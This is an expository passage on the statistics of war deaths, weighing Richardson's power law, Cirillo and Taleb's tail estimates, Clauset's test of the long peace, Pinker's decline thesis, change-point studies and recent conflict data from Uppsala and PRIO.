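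Pooling across different kinds of disaster worked well in 2025. No hurricane made landfall in the United States, and insurers' worldwide losses from natural disasters were somewhat more than 100 billion dollars, lower than in 2024 despite the fires. Large reinsurers could pay for the fires partly with premiums for storms that did not come. But a year without a major American hurricane is little evidence of whether they could pay for the worst one.

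California's FAIR Plan, a narrower pool, did much worse. The plan is funded by private insurers and covers owners who cannot find ordinary fire insurance. It ran short of money within weeks and had to collect 1 billion dollars from its member companies. The plan insured hundreds of thousands of homes, but they were the ones other insurers considered most likely to burn, and many stood in the path of the same fires.

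## The case that the risk of great wars has not fallen

Home insurers exclude war, and its death tolls have a tail about as fat as that of the losses insurers find hardest to price. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English meteorologist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, was the first to describe this tail. He also noticed that a coastline's measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter, an observation that Mandelbrot later developed into fractal geometry.

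Richardson studied wars from 1820 to 1945 and claimed that the number of deaths in a war follows a power law, now called Richardson's law. He also claimed that wars begin at random and at a constant average rate, so the chance of a new war next year is the same however long the peace has lasted. Statisticians call this memoryless pattern a Poisson process. Together the two claims describe a stationary process.

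If wars above some size occur independently and at a constant average rate of one every T years, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−t/T). When T is 100, the chance of going 80 years without such a war is 45 percent, and the chance of going 300 years without one is 5 percent. The fatter the tail, the larger the share of war deaths these rare wars cause, so a few peaceful decades are a poor guide to the danger.

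Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, cite the historian H. T. Buckle as a warning. Buckle wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining, because his country had until recently been at peace for nearly forty years, and he asked how much of the credit belonged to moral progress. Both world wars came in the following century. Cirillo and Taleb think the psychologist Steven Pinker made the same mistake when he argued in 2011 that violence has declined. Buckle's example shows that a long peace can end badly, but we can't infer from one case how often that happens.

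### Two thousand years of conflicts

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. It also includes a few mass killings by dictators, such as Stalin's and Mao's, among the 565. The average death toll was about 1.07 million, but the median was 40,000. The Second World War, with 73 million deaths, accounts for about 12 percent of the total.

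To compare conflicts across centuries, Cirillo and Taleb multiplied each death toll by the ratio of the world's population in 2015, 7.2 billion, to its population at the time. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, so its rescaled toll is about 390 million. The rescaled toll of the Second World War is about 230 million. Rescaling therefore enlarges the tolls of ancient wars and can make violence appear to decline. Clauset objects that it in effect assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb analysed the data with and without rescaling and found nearly the same tail.

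They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the unrescaled death tolls of the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. The estimated shape parameter (xi) was 1.50, which is equivalent to an alpha of 0.67, with a 95 percent range of about 0.57 to 0.80. For rescaled deaths above 145,000, xi was 1.59, an alpha of 0.63. An alpha below 1 means that the fitted curve has an infinite mean. The whole 95 percent range is below 1 here, whereas the range for epidemics included values above 1. On the unrescaled estimates, a conflict that has killed 25,000 people has about a 15 percent chance of killing more than a million and a 3 percent chance of killing more than 10 million.

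### Unreliable and missing records

Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 to 36 million deaths. The high figures come from a drop in the number of people counted in the tax census, but the rebellion may also have scattered the officials who did the counting. Historians also disagree about what counts as one war, dividing the Mongol invasions into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. Treating more than a century of fighting as a single event makes the Middle Ages look more violent, so Cirillo and Taleb split long conflicts into units of at most 25 years.

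They tested the effect of uncertain death tolls by creating 100,000 alternative histories, drawing each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates. Alpha hardly changed. They then randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, again 100,000 times. In more than 99 percent of these samples, xi stayed well above 1, and it fell below 1 only when most of the missing conflicts were among the very largest, such as the world wars. When they resampled the conflicts with replacement, xi was 1 or less in under 0.5 percent of samples.

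These tests are convincing about random errors, but historians may have overlooked small conflicts more often than large ones, the same bias that critics suspected in the epidemic data. Records since 1500 are more complete and so provide a better check. Cirillo and Taleb's unrescaled estimate for that period corresponds to an alpha of 0.71, so gaps in the ancient record do not explain the fat tail.

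### A tail that has to end

A war can't kill more people than exist, so the true mean death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb wanted to use the tools of extreme value theory, which work best for fat tails without an upper limit. So they stretched the scale of deaths to move the limit to infinity, fitted the tail on the new scale, and converted the result back.

If Y is the rescaled death toll, L is the threshold of 145,000 and H is the world population of 7.2 billion, the stretched value is

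Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The formula leaves the value of a conflict at the threshold unchanged. It changes the values of ordinary wars very little and those of near-extinctions a great deal, and a conflict that killed everybody would have an infinite Z.

| Deaths (Y) | Stretched value (Z) |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 10.01 million |
| 1 billion | 1.08 billion |
| 3.6 billion | 4.99 billion |
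| 7 billion | 25.8 billion |

The wars of China's Three Kingdoms, the deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, killed about 19 percent of humanity. No recorded conflict comes near the part of the scale that the formula distorts, so the estimate of xi stays at 1.59.

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to Z and reversed the formula:

Y = H − (H − L) · e^(−(Z − L)/H).

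The resulting distribution of Y follows the fitted power law across the wars on record but stops at 7.2 billion. Its mean is finite, and they call it the "shadow mean" because averaging the data does not reveal it. For conflicts above the threshold, the shadow mean was 36.9 million rescaled deaths. The sample average was 17.7 million, so the true mean would be about twice as high. Raising the limit to 9 billion people increases the shadow mean only to 40 million.

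The method addresses a real problem, but its result is less certain than this suggests. About three-fifths of the fitted mean comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record, so the estimate depends on the power law continuing beyond the data. The mean is also sensitive to alpha. With the published estimates, Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives about 31 million, or 1.7 times the sample average. Changing alpha from 0.63 to 0.60 is enough to raise that to their 36.9 million. With the scale held fixed, the 95 percent range for xi allows a mean from about 15 to 55 million. The sample average is probably too low, but these data can't establish by how much.

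### How long the world waits for a great war

Cirillo and Taleb also measured the gaps in time between conflicts above various sizes. The mean deviation in the table is how far a gap is from the average gap, on average.

| Deaths of at least | Average gap, actual deaths | Mean deviation | Average gap, rescaled deaths | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24 years | 35 years | 10 years | 16 years |
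| 1 million | 34 years | 48 years | 13 years | 21 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 114 years | 35 years | 47 years |
| 10 million | 133 years | 137 years | 52 years | 64 years |
| 20 million | 247 years | 261 years | 73 years | 86 years |

They concluded that sixty years without a conflict that kills 5 million people is far too short to show that such conflicts have become rarer. In a memoryless process with an average gap of 93 years, the chance of a calm lasting at least 60 years is 52 percent. With the rescaled average gap of 35 years, it is 18 percent.

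The average of 93 years probably overstates the wait in modern times, however. Of the 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500, partly because historians know less about earlier ones and partly because the world's population was too small for many earlier wars to kill millions. In a memoryless process with a constant rate, the mean deviation is about 74 percent of the average gap, or 68 years for the wars with 5 million deaths. The mean deviations in the table are larger than this at every size, as one would expect if the rate of recorded wars had changed over the two millennia. The recent calm is therefore somewhat more surprising than the 93-year average suggests, but luck could still explain it.

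For this reason Cirillo and Taleb looked for a trend only in the years since 1500. The gaps between large conflicts roughly followed the exponential curve of a memoryless process, and a short gap did not make another short one more likely. The numbers of conflicts in separate periods were also compatible with a constant rate. In their non-technical account, they write that "we cannot say" whether the world has become more peaceful. In their technical paper, they go further and conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years, which the test can't establish. The economist Michael Spagat, who questions their broader claims, accepts that the 70 years after 1945 may have been a run of good luck.

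### Clauset's test of the long peace

Clauset tested Richardson's claims on a shorter but more reliable record, the Correlates of War database, which is a standard academic source. It lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes, and civilian deaths because their share varies with the kind of war. He didn't adjust the death counts for population. On this measure, the Second World War killed 16.6 million people.

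His alpha of 0.53 applies to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that alpha, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. His goodness-of-fit test had a cut-off of 10 percent. The power law passed comfortably with 78 percent, and a memoryless process for the gaps between wars passed narrowly with 13 percent.

In a test first published in 2018, Clauset then asked whether the long peace would be unusual if nothing had changed. He called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, 19 large wars began, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and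 11 percent had a burst like that of 1914–39, when ten large wars began.

Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at their pace since 1940, the calm will not become statistically significant until about 100 years after 2003. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

Clauset's 62 percent is the chance that such a lull appears somewhere in the 181 years. The chance is much lower for the 64 years after 1939 alone. At the earlier pace, those years would have had about ten large wars, and a memoryless process with that pace produces five or fewer only about 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure overstates the evidence for a change, because people noticed this period partly for its calm. But they also had independent reasons to expect a break in 1945, such as nuclear weapons, so the 62 percent figure understates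 that evidence.

His model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, close to the 42 percent implied by one such war in 181 years. The power law he fitted gives about 37 percent, but the margin of error in alpha puts it anywhere from 14 to 74 percent. All these figures assume that the underlying risk has not changed, so they are not evidence of that.

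Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that Clauset had extended the model to a war with a billion battle deaths. The median wait was 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance of a wait under 400 years. Clauset told the magazine that he meant this as a way to probe the assumption of stable rules, not as a prediction. No such war has happened, so he inferred that the rules must have changed before the 1820s. But the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, so a war that large was impossible before then. A better conclusion is that the sizes of wars can't be entirely independent of population, which is why Cirillo and Taleb put a limit on the size of wars in their model.

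The world had more than five times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so if wars of each size remained equally common, the average person's risk of dying in one fell. Clauset accepts this, and it is compatible with his finding, which is about the number of great wars.

### How small wars become enormous

If the risk has stayed the same, some mechanism must still be able to turn small wars into enormous ones. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for this mechanism in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by intensifying. How long a war lasts explains little of its death toll. For example, Ethiopia's war against Oromo rebels killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949.

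For each conflict, they divided every year's deaths by the previous year's and called the result an escalation factor. Deaths rose about as often as they fell, and a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. In each additional year of fighting, deaths have about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling and a 1 percent chance of rising tenfold or more. These factors multiply, so two tenfold rises in a row turn a war with 5,000 deaths a year into one with 500,000. GARCH models also produce fat tails in share prices through repeated multiplication by a random factor.

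To test the idea, the researchers simulated civil wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a factor for each later year from the data. The simulated wars closely matched the sizes of real ones, although the model had no parameters to adjust. When the researchers left out escalation, the model produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less deadly, perhaps because one country has a limited supply of fighters. Wars between states showed no such tendency. Governments can conscript soldiers and raise taxes, and allies can join in.

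The evidence for wars between states is thinner, with only 97 factors from 18 wars. Clauset and colleagues therefore borrowed the factors from civil wars, made the first year 20 times as deadly and let the fighting escalate twice a year. This version matched the sizes of the 95 wars since 1823, including the world wars, while a version without escalation produced no wars that large. Every factor comes from after 1945, so if the model is right, wars can still grow to the size of a world war despite the long peace. But the researchers tried several versions, and others also fit, so the match shows only that escalation could explain the largest wars.

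### Long gaps between the same rivals

Richardson's second claim concerned wars anywhere in the world. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, instead measured how long the same two states go between conflicts. They counted threats and displays of force as well as wars, giving 2,369 intervals between 1816 and 2014. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the intervals followed a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3, or an alpha of 0.3. The gaps between conflicts worldwide, regardless of which states were involved, followed the exponential curve that Richardson's claim implies.

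If the time between conflicts for two rival states follows a power law, the chance of a conflict in the coming year falls the longer they have been quiet. But very long calms that end in renewed conflict are also normal. With an alpha of 0.3 and no upper limit, a pair that has been quiet for t years has an 81 percent chance of staying quiet for another t years, whatever t is. Decades of quiet between two former enemies are therefore some reassurance about the next year, but much less about the next century.

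Part of this pattern could come from pooling pairs that fight often with pairs that rarely do, as pooling calm and turbulent days fattens the tails of share returns. Okamoto and colleagues checked seven pairs with at least 20 intervals each, including India and Pakistan, and found a power law plausible for all seven. But they could rule out a memoryless process for only three, so the evidence for individual pairs is much weaker than for the whole collection.

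### Why failing to find a change is not finding that nothing changed

Clauset, like Cirillo and Taleb, started from the hypothesis that the risk of war is constant and found that the data do not contradict it. But a test based on few events can easily miss a real change.

If large wars, as Clauset defines them, had become half as common after 1939, the next 64 years would have brought about five on average instead of ten. A test based on a simple count would find a significant drop, at the usual 5 percent level, only if there were four or fewer. That would happen about 41 percent of the time, so the test would miss a halving of the risk more often than it detected one. Other tests can give different results. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort, writing for the University of Oslo, found evidence in the same 95 wars that they became smaller from about 1965.

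The data contain even less information about world wars. Clauset's model implies one war on the scale of the Second World War every 161 years on average. If that rate has not changed, the chance of 80 years without one was 61 percent, compared with 100 percent if such wars have become impossible. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in 1945 should therefore now give the second a probability of only 62 percent. The absence of such a war since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

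Clauset writes that any change since the Second World War "cannot have been a dramatic shift". This is reasonable for large wars in general, since five began between 1940 and 2003. But it does not follow for world wars, because the record is compatible with anything from an unchanged risk to no risk at all.

Cirillo and Taleb defend their starting hypothesis with Taleb's argument that it takes far more data to establish a fall in violence than a rise. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before relaxing, especially when a mistake could kill millions of people, but the choice of starting hypothesis still determines the conclusion. If Clauset had started by assuming that the rate of large wars halved after 1939, he would have expected about five by 2003, and five occurred.

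## The case that war has declined, and the evidence since

We need either a more sensitive test or another kind of evidence to find out whether the risk of large wars has fallen since 1939. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whom Cirillo and Taleb compared to Buckle, relies mostly on another kind of evidence. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including tribal raids, murder, slavery and torture. Only one of the book's six chapters on these declines is about the "long peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of war between great powers since 1945.

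### Pinker's argument and his reply to Taleb

Pinker names five broad causes. Governments took over the punishment of crime, which left people with less reason to take revenge or strike first. Trade made foreigners more useful alive than dead. Women gained influence in societies that men had run. Literacy, travel and the mass media made it easier to sympathise with strangers, and education encouraged people to treat violence as a problem to solve. He credits the long peace mostly to democracy, trade and international organisations, and doubts that nuclear weapons were the main reason.

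Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the long peace is a fact about the past, which he never offered as a forecast. He pointed out that in his book he repeatedly denied that great wars had become impossible and spent about a dozen pages on the fat tail of war deaths. He accepts that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage a future war might do. In his view, war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive, so it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall.

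The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their quarrel suggests. But Pinker does maintain that the chance of war between developed countries has fallen, and he cites more than the small number of such wars. States almost stopped conquering territory. They cut conscription, shortened military service and spent a smaller share of their income on their armies. The conditions that statistically predict disputes between states became rarer, and developed countries stopped planning for war with one another. Scholars had noted many of these changes more than thirty years before he wrote, so he denies that anyone invented these explanations afterwards to account for a lucky run.

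That is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but the signs are not independent of one another or of the peace they are meant to explain. Voters who have known a generation of peace will probably want smaller armies and less conscription, whether the peace came from luck or from a lower risk of war. Pinker also listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the wars that he said could hardly be as likely as in earlier centuries. About ten years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One invasion does not refute a claim about probabilities, but it shows how quickly a large state can return to planning conquest.

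### Searching for the year when wars changed

Clauset compared the wars before and after a date he had chosen in advance, whereas change-point studies estimate the date from the data. In the simplest kind, the researcher tries each possible year, fits one curve to the wars before it and another to the wars after, and keeps the year for which the two curves together make the recorded death tolls most likely. The researcher then uses simulated data to estimate how far off that year might be.

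Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied this method to the same 95 interstate wars that Clauset used, but modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the tail. The most likely year for a change was 1950, when the Korean War began. In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) discusses an earlier draft of the study and reports "considerable uncertainty" about the date, with 1965 also possible. She was more confident that a change had occurred. The number of battle deaths that a quarter of wars exceed was significantly lower after 1950.

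Cunen explains that the method assumes exactly one abrupt change, so it will produce a year for the change even if there was none, and it cannot represent a gradual decline or a cycle. She thought that she and her co-authors should perhaps have first tested whether anything had changed.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of breaks. Their method cuts the sequence of wars into segments, measures how well a single distribution fits each one, and adds a penalty for every extra cut. A low penalty produces false breaks and a high one hides real breaks, so they tested many versions on artificial power-law data. Most failed, including one that found 50 or more breaks in data that contained only one. They settled on two penalties with different faults and trusted most the breaks found with both.

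In the Correlates of War data on wars of all kinds, they found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. In a second list of wars, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, they found signs of changes around 1840, in the decades around the world wars, and in 1994. The 1994 break was clearest when they divided deaths by world population. Wars in which no state took part showed no break.

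These results contradict the idea that wars come from a stationary process, but they are only partly reassuring. Fagan and colleagues describe 1910 to 1950 as a "great violence" with a beginning and an end. On this reading, the years after 1950 were calm mainly in comparison with an exceptional period. If the process could change for the worse around 1910 without much warning, it could do so again.

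### One test and two starting dates

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, used a simpler test whose arithmetic anyone can check. Gleditsch's list has 362 wars from 1816 to 1945. Only one of them, the Second World War, killed as many as 781 people per 100,000 of the world's population. If each of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 had the same 1-in-362 chance of being that deadly, the chance that none would be is

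(1 − 1/362)^212 = 56 percent.

So the absence of another such war proves almost nothing. Lowering the threshold to the First World War, with 499 deaths per 100,000, brings the figure to 31 percent, and lowering it to the American Civil War, with 52, brings it to 17 percent. Including the next deadliest war, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, raises the figure to 47 percent because that war began after 1945. With 1945 as the dividing line, no threshold gave a significant result.

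Moving the dividing line from 1945 to 1950 turns weak evidence of a decline into strong evidence. The Chinese Civil War and the Korean War then fall in the earlier period, which now contains all eight of the deadliest wars per head. If nothing had changed, there would be only a 1 or 2 percent chance that none of the roughly 200 later wars would match them. The change-point studies also point to 1950, but they share most of their data with this test, so they don't independently confirm it.

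Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel give a historical argument for the later date in *After the Hemoclysm* ("hemoclysm" means a flood of blood). In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country, failed with enormous losses, and settled for roughly the old border. The war came close to going nuclear. American and Soviet leaders learned from it to think in terms of limited war, which American planners had hardly considered before. This is plausible, but historians could make a similar argument for 1945 or the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

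### Deaths or deaths per head

Both sides of the dispute can be right about the same wars if they measure different things. Spagat and colleagues found that war killed almost one and a half times as many soldiers in an average year after 1950 as in an average year of the nineteenth century. But the world's population had grown so much that an average person's chance of dying in battle was less than half as high as before.

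Dividing war deaths by population is the right way to measure the risk to a random person, but a poor way to tell whether states have become less inclined to fight, because population growth alone can lower deaths per head. Spagat and van Weezel acknowledge that their result depends on this adjustment and does not refute Clauset's finding about absolute numbers. Fagan and colleagues add that a sharp change in population growth can move a break or create one. They suspect this happened with a break they found in the data for the 1950s.

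Researchers also get different answers depending on which feature of the distribution they study. Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws to the interstate wars before and after the end of the Second World War and found almost the same tail exponent (alpha), 0.54 and 0.55. Alpha would be exactly the same if every war after 1945 had killed half as many people as it would have earlier, so it can't be used to detect that kind of decline. In their fitted curves, about 10 percent of the earlier wars exceed 800,000 battle deaths, compared with perhaps 5 percent of the later ones, though the second figure is based on very few wars.

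Cirillo and Taleb's much longer record has the opposite problem, because a recent change can disappear among hundreds of older wars. Spagat and van Weezel compare the record's 565 conflicts to coin flips. Suppose a coin is fair for 500 flips, then lands heads only 30 percent of the time for the last 65. The 565 flips should produce about 270 heads, which is quite normal for a fair coin. A test of the whole series would miss the change, but a test of the last 65 flips would probably find it. As of 2018, other researchers could not run such a test on the death tolls because Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data.

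The far tail is uncertain under any of these approaches. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested their 24 supposed power laws, the data on wars were consistent with a power law, but a lognormal distribution fitted them about equally well. Spagat and van Weezel add that the postwar record would also fit a power law cut off at 5 million battle deaths, because no war since 1945 has come close to that size.

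### What the lists of wars leave out

Most of these studies use the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, which Spagat and colleagues consider badly biased. For the period before 1920, it generally includes a war only if Britain and France had diplomatic relations with the states on both sides. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European powers were conquering much of both regions. It shows China at peace until 1884, although China had fought Britain in two Opium Wars. The list also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look calmer than it was, which would hide any later decline.

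Spagat and colleagues prefer Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that each killed at least 500 people on the battlefield. The sides need not be recognised states. The nineteenth century had slightly less than a third as many battle deaths per year as the period after 1950 in the Correlates of War list, but more than two-thirds as many in Project Mars.

The table uses their figures to compare the number of wars after 1950 with the number that would have begun if the pace of 1800–1950 had continued.

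| Soldiers killed | Wars, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 203 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The probability that chance alone would produce so large a fall in the total number of wars is below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, it is about 3 percent. There is no fall in the number of wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers. But that result depends on the baseline, because a comparison with 1900–50 alone would raise the expected number of these wars from four to about eight.

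Spagat and colleagues warn against reading the bottom row as proof that nothing changed. Even for wars above the median size, their test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a real fall of 30 percent, and an even lower chance for larger, rarer wars. The warning is fair, but the test's weakness limits their own conclusion just as much. They have good evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but much less evidence about the wars that cause most of the deaths.

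Counting only battle deaths also leaves out most of the people some wars killed. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 million people, mostly through famine and disease, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. Until the Second World War, disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did. Deaths from disease have become much rarer, at least in the armies of rich countries, so lists of battle deaths understate any decline.

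The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that medicine biases the counts in the other direction. Armies now save many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so a war can be as violent as an earlier one and still have fewer deaths. Suppose a war leaves 4,000 soldiers dead or wounded. If three are wounded for each one killed, 1,000 die, just enough for the Correlates of War to list it. If the ratio is ten to one, only about 360 die and the war is left out. Spagat and colleagues accept that this happens but count the saved lives as part of the decline. They are right about the risk of dying, but Fazal's objection stands on whether states have become more peaceful, because better field hospitals do not make a government less willing to attack.

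### Starting wars and letting them grow

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought much of this dispute came from treating "war" as a single quantity. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he separated how often states start conflicts, how far those conflicts escalate, and how deadly they become. He measured the first by counting uses of force relative to the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. Limiting the count to these pairs matters because there are many more states than in 1945, and most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Chad, have neither the means nor a reason to fight.

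He found that states started conflicts more often during the Cold War than before it, and much less often after it ended. That pattern does not fit a long peace beginning in 1945. He found no comparable fall in how far wars escalate or how deadly they become. Like Clauset, he fitted power laws to the wars before and after the end of the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that the exponent was the same in both periods.

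His distinction helps reconcile the other studies. States can start fewer wars, as the Project Mars figures suggest, while each war keeps the same small chance of becoming enormous. Clauset's later work on escalation found a way for this to happen. Under this pattern, the total danger would fall only in proportion to the number of wars, and would rise again if states began to fight more often.

### The wars since 2022

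*UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of the latest Uppsala Conflict Data Program figures, lists 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in records going back to 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. The programme counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, so many of the 65 were small. Thirteen reached 1,000 deaths in the year, the programme's threshold for a war, the most since 1992.

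The programme's total of about 245,000 deaths for 2025 covers more than these 65 conflicts. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), attributes about 153,000 of the deaths to conflicts involving a state and 14,500 to fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels. The remaining 76,500 were civilians whom governments or armed groups killed deliberately, most of them in Sudan. PRIO sometimes calls the whole total "battle-related", which misleads anyone comparing it with the battle deaths in older lists of wars.

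Figures for recent years are also provisional. Rustad's summary on PRIO's website gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, while PRIO's press release gives 245,000. For 2024, Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg of the Uppsala programme first reported almost 160,000 deaths, but a year later the figure was about 188,000.

Corrections of this size do not affect the direction of the change. According to Rustad, conflicts involving states killed more people from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty years. This is strong evidence against one part of Pinker's thesis, the decline in civil war and other conflicts after the Cold War, which he had always called tentative. The statistical studies don't cover these recent deaths because their data end between 2007 and 2011, so the 1994 break that Fagan and colleagues found may mark the start of a lull that has since ended.

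Recent years are much weaker evidence about the largest wars. Russia's war against Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths that year. At that rate, matching the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War would take 175 years. All the conflicts involving states in 2025 killed about 2 people per 100,000, compared with roughly 130 a year during the Second World War. These comparisons don't show that another world war has become less likely, because the years before 1914 were also far less deadly than those that followed.

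The new data allow a small test of Clauset's numbers on wars he had not used. Only one war between states from 2004 to 2025, the war in Ukraine, seems to have been large by his definition (at least 26,625 battle deaths). At the pre-1940 rate, we would expect between three and four such wars in that period, and at the slower rate of 1940–2003, between one and two. Exactly one is about three times as likely at the slower rate, which is slight evidence that large interstate wars have become less common.

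But each large war could also become an enormous one. Under the power law Clauset fitted, about 6 percent of wars that reach 94,700 battle deaths go on to equal the Second World War. That figure ignores everything particular to the war in Ukraine, including the nuclear weapons that have so far kept Russia and NATO from fighting each other directly. It still explains why a rise in the number of wars between states is worrying even if most stay small. Rustad notes that the rise continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

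Spagat and colleagues calculated that the fall they found since 1950 among the deadliest quarter of conventional wars would stop being statistically significant if four more such wars began between 2012 and 2031. They counted Ukraine as almost certainly the first. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 was probably another, and Sudan's civil war may be a third.
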